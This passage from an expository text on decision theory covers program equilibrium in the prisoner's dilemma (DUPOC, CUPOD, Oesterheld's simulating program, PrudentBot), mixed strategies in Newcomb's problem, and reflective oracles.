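A more robust program would ask what the other program does, however it is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study one they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". For a given number *k*, DUPOC(*k*) works as follows:

1. It reads the other program's code.
2. It goes through every string of up to *k* characters and checks whether the string is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with DUPOC(*k*).
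3. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates. If it finds none, it defects.

The predictor in the model with two proof systems followed nearly the same rule when it decided whether to fill the opaque box.

If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. It therefore defects against a program that always defects, and it cooperates with one that always cooperates, provided *k* is large enough for it to find a proof. Even the trivial fact that a program which always defects will defect can't be proved in 10 characters, but Critch and colleagues think a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be enough to prove it in any reasonable proof system.

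When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other cooperates, so a proof would seem to need an endless series of proofs about proofs, which could never fit into *k* characters. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, around 95% expected both to defect.

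### Why both programs find the proof

The result depends on Löb's theorem, which applies to sentences that would be true if they were provable. The bounded version, which Critch proved in 2019, keeps track of the lengths of proofs. Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*. Let *f*(*k*) be a limit on proof length that a program can compute, that increases with *k*, and that stays above some fixed multiple of the logarithm of *k* once *k* is large. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every *k* above some number,

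if *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*[*k*] is true.

Then the system can also prove *p*[*k*] itself for every *k* above some possibly larger number.

To apply this to DUPOC, let *p*[*k*] be the statement that DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy, and let *f*(*k*) equal *k*. If *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters, DUPOC(*k*) finds it and cooperates, so *p*[*k*] is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the program's code. By the theorem, the system can then prove *p*[*k*] itself. For large *k* that proof fits within the limit, so both copies find it and cooperate.

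The proof of the theorem explains how the regress disappears. Let C be the statement that the two programs cooperate.

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a short proof, then C". A standard technique in logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose that L has a short proof. By checking it line by line, the proof system can also prove that L has a short proof.
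3. Combine the proof of L with the proof that L has a short proof. Together they give a proof of C, somewhat longer than the proof of L.
4. If this proof of C has at most *k* characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 establish that if L has a short proof, then C. This is equivalent to L, so the steps are a proof of L.
6. That proof of L is itself short. The system can therefore complete the argument and prove C, and both programs find this proof.

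These steps don't require an infinite chain of proofs about proofs, because L refers to its own provability in a single sentence. The order in which the programs go through the possible proofs doesn't matter either, as long as they would find a proof of C if there were one of at most *k* characters.

The size of *k* matters because step 2 makes the proof longer. Critch and colleagues assume that a proof system can verify one of its own proofs using at most a fixed multiple of that proof's length. They also assume that the system can express any computable function, use abbreviations, and write the number *k* in about log *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues build a specific system and prove a weaker bound for it, in which the length of the verification grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker bound is still enough, because the argument is the same for every *k* except where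 the number *k* is written out. The proofs that need verifying therefore grow only about as fast as a power of log *k*, and any such power is smaller than *k* once *k* is large enough.

"Eventually" could require a very large *k*. The sixteenth power of the binary logarithm of *k* stays below *k* only once *k* exceeds about 3 × 10³². This is a rough illustration of an upper bound, and the real threshold is probably far lower, but nobody has computed it. If *k* is too small for the proof to fit, both searches end without finding one and both programs defect.

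The result is consistent with the rule that at most one of two programs can simulate the other to the end, because neither DUPOC simulates the other. Each runs for an extremely long time, but there is a short proof of what it will do.

Two copies of DUPOC are a program equilibrium when *k* is large. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so no program can get 5 against it, and the best any program can get is 3. The equilibrium also holds under many changes to the code, because DUPOC cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it, including some that follow a different rule. For example, Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". This program cooperates with copies of itself and with DUPOC.

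In a probabilistic version, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. For large *k*, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. When *q* is 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

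DUPOC has a mirror image, CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD(*k*) defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program will defect against it, and cooperates otherwise. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so it seems the more cooperative of the two.

For large *k*, however, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. If there is a short proof that they defect, both find it and defect, so the same theorem applies with defection in place of cooperation. Critch and colleagues extend this to human institutions, which can also read each other's rules. They warn that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to expect defection may begin to defect when they become more transparent. They suggest that institutions expecting to become transparent should first adopt rules more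 like DUPOC's. The analogy is suggestive, but institutions don't search for formal proofs, so the theorem doesn't establish that they would behave this way.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for every *k* in their proof system, and have checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Their argument has three steps:

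1. Take any valid proof and swap the names of the two actions, cooperation and defection, wherever they occur. In their system, the result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the actions in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, and the reverse. When the two meet, DUPOC therefore finds the proof it is looking for exactly when CUPOD finds the mirror image of that proof. If both searches succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
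3. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Both searches must therefore fail, which leaves DUPOC with 5 and CUPOD with 0.

Critch and colleagues considered an argument from symmetry, but saw that swapping the actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem with a system that treats the two actions alike. Its only axiom about them is that one is the number 0 and the other is 1, without saying which. Their proof therefore settles the question for that system, but doesn't automatically extend to a system that treats the actions' names differently.

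CUPOD's search fails even though DUPOC defects. DUPOC defects because its own search found nothing, and a proof of this may need more than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that such proofs can't always fit by using the diagonal argument again, applied to proof length instead of running time. Their contrary program looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of something false. So it finds none and defects. Now suppose that whenever a search failed, what the program did next could be proved in at most *k* characters. Then there would be a proof of that length that this program defects, and its search would have found it.

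For some pairs of programs, nobody knows whether the proof they need would fit within their length limit. The answer is linked to the open question in logic of whether a system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols reaches a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues settle the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs and show that the other nine depend on proofs of this kind.

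### Programs with partial knowledge of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive a belief about the other program instead of its code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted. It depends on the program actually submitted, but different programs can produce the same belief. Full access to the source code corresponds to a belief that gives probability 1 to the right program, and no access corresponds to a belief that is the same whatever the other player submits.

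A version of DUPOC for players who are uncertain about each other's programs uses a threshold. It adds up the probabilities of all the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it if its identity were known, and cooperates if the total reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the belief gives 0.9 to such programs and 0.1 to one that always defects. The program then cooperates, and gets 0 if the other player submitted the defector, so it lacks DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation.

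Partial knowledge can also be useless. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that takes any action she likes and looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players can do this, program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria without randomisation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If both programs cooperated, one player could replace hers with a lookalike that defects. The other program would receive the same belief as before and still cooperate, so the first player's payoff would rise from 3 to 5.

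Cooperation therefore depends on whether the other player's information would change if her action did. A program could know the author, length and programming language of the other program and still have no basis for rewarding cooperation. Similarly, if each player can test the other's program on a list of inputs but can't read the code, a program could cooperate in every test and defect on any other input. Testing can support cooperation only if a program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

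Neal's category predictor has the same limitation. It predicts from the chooser's height and birthplace, and she can switch from one box to two without changing either. Like CDT, the theorem holds one player's program fixed while the other player changes hers, so it doesn't show that the chooser should take both boxes. Under EDT, a player might count her own decision to defect as evidence about which program a similar player has submitted.

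More knowledge helps programs detect defection, but it also changes the inputs they respond to, so it may not always make more cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether, in general, outcomes that players can sustain with less knowledge remain possible when they have more.

### Copying a simulation that stops at random

A program that can't find a proof might still be able to run the other program and see what it does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, turned this into a rule that avoids the endless regress. His program uses a small probability *e*, for example 0.1:

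1. With probability *e*, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to its own code, and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But every program in this chain has a probability *e* of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain contains more than *n* programs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of programs in a chain, counting the original one, is

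*e* × 1 + *e*(1 − *e*) × 2 + *e*(1 − *e*)² × 3 + … = 1/*e*.

With *e* at 0.1, the average chain contains 10 programs, and about one in 200 contains more than 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and every earlier program does the same. Both players therefore cooperate, however long the chain is.

Now suppose somebody submits a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with probability 0.1, which gives the defector 5. Otherwise it simulates the defector, sees it defect and defects too, which gives the defector 1. The defector's average payoff is

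0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4,

compared with 3 for a program that cooperates. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that cooperates with probability *q* averages 1.4 + 2.5*q* − 0.9*q*², which rises steadily to 3 as *q* goes from 0 to 1. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore a program equilibrium. With these payoffs, this is true as long as *e* is no more than 1/3.

With the payoffs of Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets $101,000 on average, and one that always cooperates gets $1,000,000. Two-boxing against a predictor that is 90% accurate was also worth $101,000. The amounts match because Oesterheld's program treats a defector as a cooperator one time in ten, just as that predictor mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer one time in ten. Oesterheld's program never treats a program that always cooperates as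 a defector.

Random stopping also changes the outcome against a contrary program that simulates Oesterheld's program and does the opposite. With a fixed stopping point, the answer flipped at each level of simulation. With random stopping, let *r* be the probability that Oesterheld's program cooperates. The contrary program cooperates with probability 1 − *r*, so *r* = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 1/(2 − *e*), or about 0.53. The two programs take the same action about half the time, so Oesterheld's program predicts this opponent no better than a coin toss. But the contrary program averages about 2.4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

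Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In a single game between programs, the simulation takes the place of the previous round. Oesterheld generalized this into a method for turning strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for games played once, and proved that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

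A program that simulates can also cooperate with one that looks for proofs. Suppose DUPOC meets Oesterheld's program. If there is a short proof that Oesterheld's program certainly cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates whether or not it simulates DUPOC, so the claim that it certainly cooperates is true if that claim has a short proof. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, both programs cooperate once *k* is large enough, even though they share no code.

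### Simulating several players

Oesterheld's program may never finish running if it has more than one opponent. If each of three players simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *e*, each simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. When *e* is 0.1, this average is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow at every level.

A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but that simulation might not show which opponent to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. If Player 1 simulates Player 2 and sees it defect, Player 1 can't tell whether Player 2 defected for its own gain or simulated Player 3, saw it defect and retaliated.

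Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program choose its place in an imaginary repeated game before it simulates anything:

1. The program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below *e*. This count is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately.
3. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, in each of the earlier rounds. It does this by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the beginning.
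4. It then has a full history of what everyone did, and chooses an action by following a strategy for the repeated game.

The simulations can't go deeper than the count from step 1, so the programs halt. No program can detect whether it is running inside a simulation. Without further changes, the expected running time would still be infinite when *e* is small, because the programs mostly repeat the same simulations. If they store and reuse their results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/*e*.

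In the example, Players 2 and 3 can now cooperate in equilibrium. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 5. If the others detect it, Player 1's punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 3, and the remaining player's retaliation lowers it by another 3. The others detect the defection with probability at least 1 − *e*, so a player gains nothing on average by defecting as long as *e* is at most 1/6.

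If all the programs receive the same random list, they can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in this way, but if each has its own list, some cooperative outcomes are impossible. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10, but a pirate who defects can take 14, and those who don't defect then usually get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, each of the three gets 9.

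Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same in every simulated round. Each of the others sees either defection in every round or no defection. With probability 1/4, a pirate sees none and cooperates. But this pirate's list is independent of the first pirate's, so the first pirate may still defect in the real game. Whatever punishments the others use, the first pirate averages more than 10.6, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With a shared list, the others would see a defection in their simulations whenever the first pirate really defected.

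The problem doesn't arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Lewis's prisoner's dilemma has this form, because the thousand depends only on a prisoner's own act and the million only on the other prisoner's. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games of this form, their programs can sustain any outcome that doesn't require coordinated random choices and gives every player more than the others could hold her to. In other games, more complicated simulating programs can sustain some further outcomes, but without shared randomness they can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-matching programs can.

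### Cooperating with programs that always cooperate

DUPOC and Oesterheld's program both cooperate with a program that always cooperates. They get 3, although they could get 5 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to making concessions to rocks because they happened not to fall on you. The post allows an exception for things whose welfare the agent cares about, but then the payoffs would be different and the game wouldn't be a true prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent would be a predictor that fills the box for everybody. A chooser who knew this would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, and no decision theory would advise against it.

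One response is PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues proposed in 2014. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. Critch and colleagues suggest that such programs could eliminate unconditional cooperators from a population. Unconditional defectors would then find it harder to survive, since they would have no programs left to exploit.

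The second test is difficult for a bounded program. To pass it, a program like DUPOC must defect against the unconditional defector, and it does so because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. PrudentBot must then prove that this search fails, and that proof may exceed its own limit. Bárász and colleagues gave PrudentBot a stronger proof system for this test, but they placed no limits on its search. Duclaux and colleagues show that a bounded PrudentBot exists and that it defects against unconditional cooperators. But whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, depends on the same open question about consistency proofs. If the proofs it needs are too long, two copies of PrudentBot get 1 each, while two copies of DUPOC get 3 each. Allowing longer proofs in the second test would help, because checking every string always proves that a failed finite search fails, but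 that proof could be enormously longer than the original limit.

### The cost of finding out

DUPOC's search is too slow to be practical as written. With 100 printable characters, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of 20 characters, and useful proofs are much longer. Critch and colleagues accept this, but point out that the programs don't have to search alphabetically. If both try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This would work for programs whose authors had prepared the proof in advance. Other pairs would need a more general search method, which is likely to be slower the more varied the code it has to handle.

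Cooper and colleagues see a bigger difficulty in that some programs are very hard to prove anything about. Their example is a large neural network, which is easy to run but may be too hard to analyse. Simulation has an advantage here because it needs only the other program's output.

Lowering *e* from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the average payoff of a program that always defects from 1.4 to 1.04, but it lengthens the average chain of simulations between two copies of Oesterheld's program from 10 to 100. Oesterheld's program also does slightly worse than DUPOC against unconditional defectors, averaging 0.9 instead of 1 when *e* is 0.1. Critch and colleagues argue that a well-designed proof search could be more efficient than mutual simulation, because a single proof can replace the whole chain. Proof is attractive when both programs have simple code and a common format for proofs, while simulation works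 better when the code is opaque but takes little compute to run.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games might also describe language models that follow prompts written by different people, with the prompts as the programs. A model that reads another's prompt can only estimate what the other will do, so it would lack both DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation and Oesterheld's guarantee that two copies always cooperate.

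### CDT and the choice of a program

A player doesn't need EDT or a policy-choosing theory to submit a program that cooperates. Suppose she follows CDT and knows that the other player has submitted DUPOC. If she submits a program that always defects, DUPOC will find no proof of cooperation and will defect, so she gets 1. If she submits DUPOC too, she gets 3. Her program is an input to the other program, so her choice affects what the other program does. CDT counts this effect, just as it counted the effect of accepting a device that forces the chooser to take one box.

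But CDT gives different advice about what the program should do once it is running. By then the other program has its input, and nothing the first program does can change the other's output. A program that applied CDT would therefore defect to gain an extra 1 or 2. DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate, and it couldn't prove that about this program, so both would defect. A player who follows CDT therefore does better by submitting a program that doesn't follow CDT.

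Drescher's chooser takes both boxes once she has computed the forecast, but DUPOC cooperates once it has proved that the other program will cooperate, even though defecting would then yield 5 instead of 3. A policy-choosing theorist can regard this as the rational choice for the program itself. A causal theorist can reply that DUPOC isn't choosing anything and, like the locked device, only carries out a choice its author made earlier. Program equilibrium doesn't settle this disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't affect the outcome when people can commit to programs that others can read.

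Even then, the best program to submit depends on what the others are likely to submit. Suppose a player thinks that a fraction *w* of the others will submit a program that always cooperates, and the rest will submit DUPOC. A program that always defects has an expected payoff of 5*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 4*w*, while DUPOC gets 3 from everyone. If she had to choose between always defecting and DUPOC, under CDT she should choose DUPOC only if she expected fewer than half of the others to cooperate unconditionally.

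## When it pays to choose at random

Oesterheld's program uses chance to decide when to stop simulating. A chooser in Newcomb's problem can also use chance for the choice itself, taking only the opaque box with some probability *p* and both boxes otherwise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Even a predictor that knows *p* may be unable to tell which choice will result. The problem therefore has to specify what such a predictor does with the opaque box, and that rule determines whether choosing at random earns the chooser more money.

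### Nozick's rule

In the first endnote of his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the chooser randomises. She then gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes only the opaque one, so she averages (1 − *p*) × $1,000, where *p* is her probability of taking only the opaque box. Always taking both would get her $1,000, and predictably taking one would get her $1,000,000. Weber includes this rule in his version of the game and shows that the chooser in it never strictly prefers a mixed strategy to a definite choice.

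Neal thinks the rule against choosing at random has no motivation. He finds it as odd to penalise a method that people commonly use in games as it would be to leave the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involved logarithms. The rule also fails Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, because two people who both take one box will find different amounts in it if only one of them flipped a coin to decide.

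But dropping the rule can violate Neal's own condition that nothing the chooser knows should change her probability that the forecast is right, given her act. Suppose half of all choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and it is right 80% of the time. A chooser who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full. She can then be certain that the forecast was right if her coin selects one box and wrong if it selects both.

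For such cases, Neal suggests a weaker condition, that her overall probability of a correct forecast stay at the predictor's accuracy. This holds here, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. However, once she knows the box is full, under both EDT and CDT she should ignore the coin and take both boxes. She can follow her mixed strategy only if something binds her to the coin's result or she follows a theory under which she should carry out the best policy.

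### Predictors that respond to the probability

A student once asked Scott Aaronson why the chooser can't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, answered with a predictor that works out *p* and fills the box with that same probability. The coin and the filling of the box are independent, so the chooser's average payoff in dollars is

*p*² × 1,000,000 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*)² × 1,000 = 1,000 + 999,000*p*.

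This is highest when *p* is 1. As Neal points out, EDT therefore sets *p* to 1, while CDT sets it to 0. EDT treats her choice of *p* as evidence of how likely the box is to be full, whereas CDT treats that likelihood as already fixed, so lowering *p* can only help. The two theories now disagree about probabilities instead of acts, and Aaronson concluded that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox.

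Aaronson had taken the same view in a comment under his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). A reader had suggested that quantum randomness would make even an exact copy of a person choose differently. He replied that the paradox would still arise if the predictor knew the quantum state of her brain, because the predictor would need only the probabilities of her choices.

A predictor can follow this rule without calculating *p* by simulating the chooser once, with fresh random numbers, and filling the box if the simulated chooser takes one box. When *p* is 1/2, this predictor is right only half the time, even though it knows everything about the chooser except how her coin will land.

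Neal also mentions a convention that spares the predictor this embarrassment. If an observer can see *p*, a forecast of one-boxing counts as correct whenever *p* is at least 1/2. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is the likelier act. A chooser who takes one box with probability 0.51 always finds the million, and 49% of the time she takes the visible $1,000 as well, so she averages

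$1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490.

If the predictor requires *p* to be strictly above 1/2, the chooser has no best probability, because she can always move a little closer to 1/2. Her average payoff approaches $1,000,500 without reaching it. Demski's predictor, which required 95%, let the chooser gain at most about $50 by randomizing.

Under this rule, the chooser can take the extra $1,000 some of the time without emptying the box, as long as *p* stays above 1/2, whereas under Aaronson's rule every reduction in *p* makes an empty box more likely. However, the chooser at 0.51 is as tempted to take both boxes as the one at 0.8, because she knows the box is full before she looks at the coin. A program that always obeys its coin can earn the $1,000,490 on average, but one that applies EDT or CDT after working out the forecast will take both boxes, and a predictor that can foresee this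 will leave the box empty.

### Three noisy simulations

Neal considers a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts but can't measure her brain precisely. It adds randomness to each simulation to represent what it doesn't know, runs three simulations, and forecasts the majority choice. For simplicity, he assumes that the simulations differ only because the chooser deliberately randomises. The real chooser and the three simulated ones then each take one box with probability *p*, independently of one another.

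At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two can do so. The real chooser's average payoff in dollars is therefore

*u* = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

and its rate of change as *p* rises is

d*u*/d*p* = 6,000,000*p*(1 − *p*) − 1,000.

This is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6,000. The solution *p* ≈ 0.99983 gives the maximum, an average of $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than she gets by always taking one box.

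She gains by choosing at random because it does no harm if only one simulation takes both boxes. Let *s* be her small probability of taking both boxes. The real chooser gains *s* × $1,000 on average from the transparent box. She loses the million only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3*s*². When *s* is small enough, her average gain is larger than her average loss.

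The effect is easier to see with a large prize of only $10,000 in the opaque box. In that case *p*(1 − *p*) must equal 1/60, so the best *p* is about 0.983, and she averages $10,008.43, a gain of $8.43. The gain is roughly the square of the small prize divided by twelve times the large one, so dividing the large prize by a hundred multiplies the gain by about a hundred.

More simulations also help her, because the majority depends less on any one of them. With five simulations instead of three, and the original prizes, the best *p* is about 0.9942 and the gain is $3.87. As the number of simulations grows, the majority almost always matches her more likely act, and the gain approaches $500.

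| How the predictor decides whether to fill the box | Best *p* | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Fills it with probability *p*, or simulates once | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Majority of three simulations | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| Majority of five simulations | 0.9942 | $1,000,003.87 |
| Fills it whenever *p* is above 1/2 | Just above 0.5 | Just under $1,000,500 |

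So far this is an outside observer's calculation. The chooser herself also has to be willing to randomise when she is deliberating. As in the case with a single simulation, she can't tell whether she is real, but now there are three simulated versions of her, so her probability of being the real one is 1/4. If she is real, taking one box instead of both costs her $1,000. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations split, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and taking one box then gains $1,000,000 for the real chooser. On average, taking one box instead of both is worth

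−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

This expression is zero at the same value of *p* as before. Neal assumes that the probability the chooser settles on tells her what the other versions will do, and that the way her own coin lands tells her nothing more. Under this assumption, EDT and CDT agree on the value of each act. At *p* ≈ 0.99983 she is indifferent between the acts, so she won't regret either result of the coin. The choice is also stable, because the expression is negative at a slightly higher *p*, which gives her a reason to lower it, and positive at a slightly lower *p*, which gives her a reason to raise it.

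Always taking both boxes is also stable. If *p* is 0, the other two simulations never disagree, so the chooser can't fill the box by changing her choice, and changing it costs her $250 on average. A CDT chooser who expects every version of herself to take both boxes therefore has no reason to change, and the real chooser gets $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, because that simulation always determines what goes into the box. The two stable points lie on either side of the equation's other solution, near *p* = 0.00017. An agent that starts below it and keeps adjusting moves down to 0, and one that starts above it moves up to 0.99983. Someone comparing whole policies would pick the better of the two stable points.

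Neal thinks the eight cents refute the idea that a chooser and her simulations are the same person and must make the same choice. The eight cents do show that it can help if their choices sometimes differ. But policy-choosing theories require only that every version run the same procedure, and here they all toss a coin with the same *p*.

### When no definite choice is ratifiable

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser who never randomises gives up very little under most of these rules. In some other problems, an agent that reasons causally can't settle on any definite choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes one such problem, the simplified adversarial offer. The first option always yields 1/2. The second yields 1 if a separate run of the agent's program on the same problem picks the first option, and 0 otherwise.

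If the program is deterministic, both runs make the same choice, so the second option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it. If she is sure that she will take the first option, the separate run must take it too. The second option would then yield 1, so she prefers it. If she is sure that she will take the second option, it yields 0 and she prefers the first. Neither option is therefore ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best by its causal effects once the agent takes for granted that she will choose it.

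Oesterheld and colleagues use the problem to argue against theories that assume agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent would know how much each option pays and which one she was going to choose, and would then choose the other. Her situation is like Contrary's, but she has a better motive, because doing the opposite of what she expects appears to pay.

She can settle on a strategy by randomising. Suppose each run takes the second option with probability *x*, independently of the other. The second option is then worth 1 − *x* on average. If this is more than 1/2, she wants to take the second option every time, and if it is less, she never wants to. The only ratifiable mixture therefore has *x* = 1/2, where both options are worth the same. Its expected value is 0.5, which is no more than she would get by always taking the first option.

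Someone designing the agent would look for the best *x* for the whole program. With *x* as the policy, the average payoff is

½(1 − *x*) + *x*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *x*)(½ + *x*).

The rate of change is ½ − 2*x*, so the best policy takes the second option a quarter of the time and earns 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

| Probability of taking the second option | Value of the second option | Average payoff of the policy |
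|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *x* makes the agent take the second option more often, but it also makes the separate run pick the first option less often, which lowers the value of the second option. A test of ratifiability leaves out the effect on the separate run, because nothing the agent does now can change that run. At *x* = 1/4, the second option is worth 0.75 and the first only 0.5, so by CDT the agent should abandon the mixture and always take the second. A program that reasoned this way would take the second option in both runs and get nothing. The designer counts both effects, because changing the program changes both runs.

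In the case of the three simulations, the best policy and the ratifiable one coincided because the chooser thought that she might be any of the four versions of herself, so her causal reasoning included the effect of a simulated choice on the box. The same uncertainty would make them coincide here. Suppose the agent thinks that she is equally likely to be either run and cares only about what the paid run receives. If she is the paid run, taking the second option instead of the first gains her (1 − *x*) − ½ on average. If she is the separate run, taking the second option reduces the paid run's average payoff by *x*, because the paid run then loses 1 whenever it takes the second option. The gain and the loss balance when *x* is 1/4. An agent who is certain that she is the paid run considers only the first effect, and her ratifiable mixture earns less.

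### Reflective oracles

To find a ratifiable mixture, an agent may need to know how likely her own program is to make each choice, even though the program's choice depends on the answer. Simulating the program fails because each run starts another. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it works for ordinary programs but not, in general, for programs that use the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an imaginary device that can answer such questions. A program gives it the code of some program *M* and a threshold *t*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *t*. *M* always outputs 0 or 1, and may consult the same device. The answers follow three rules:

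- If the probability is above *t*, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below *t*, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly *t*, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability.

The third rule keeps the device consistent by letting the oracle answer at random when a program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows the random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can satisfy the rules for every program and threshold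 at once.

They then use the oracle to build agents that follow CDT. Suppose an agent has two acts, 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

1. She has a model that gives the outcome of each act. Other agents can be part of this model, and so can copies of her.
2. She writes a helper program that runs the model for both acts and outputs 1 with probability (payoff of act 1 − payoff of act 0 + 1)/2. Averaged over everything uncertain, this is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected payoff.
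3. She asks the oracle whether the helper outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. She performs act 1 if it says yes and act 0 if it says no.

In the simplified adversarial offer, let act 1 mean taking the second option. The helper outputs 1 with probability (1.5 − *x*)/2. If *x* were below 1/2, that probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always say yes and *x* would be 1. If *x* were above 1/2, the oracle would always say no and *x* would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* must be 1/2, which is the ratifiable mixture. The oracle's random answers make the agent's choice random, so she doesn't need a coin. But she still earns 0.5, because the oracle helps her find what CDT recommends rather than the better policy.

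A CDT agent with this oracle takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her model treats the prediction as fixed, so taking both is always worth more, and the oracle never has to answer at random. A predictor with the same oracle can use it to predict her choice, even though she can also use it to predict the predictor, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The oracle lets the two predict each other fully, which ordinary programs can't do by simulation, but the CDT agent still doesn't get the million.

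A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several of these agents play a game, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask. Matching pennies, for example, is one round of Hibbard's prediction game with heads and tails instead of 0 and 1. If both players make definite choices, the loser would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time. Agents with a reflective oracle play this equilibrium.

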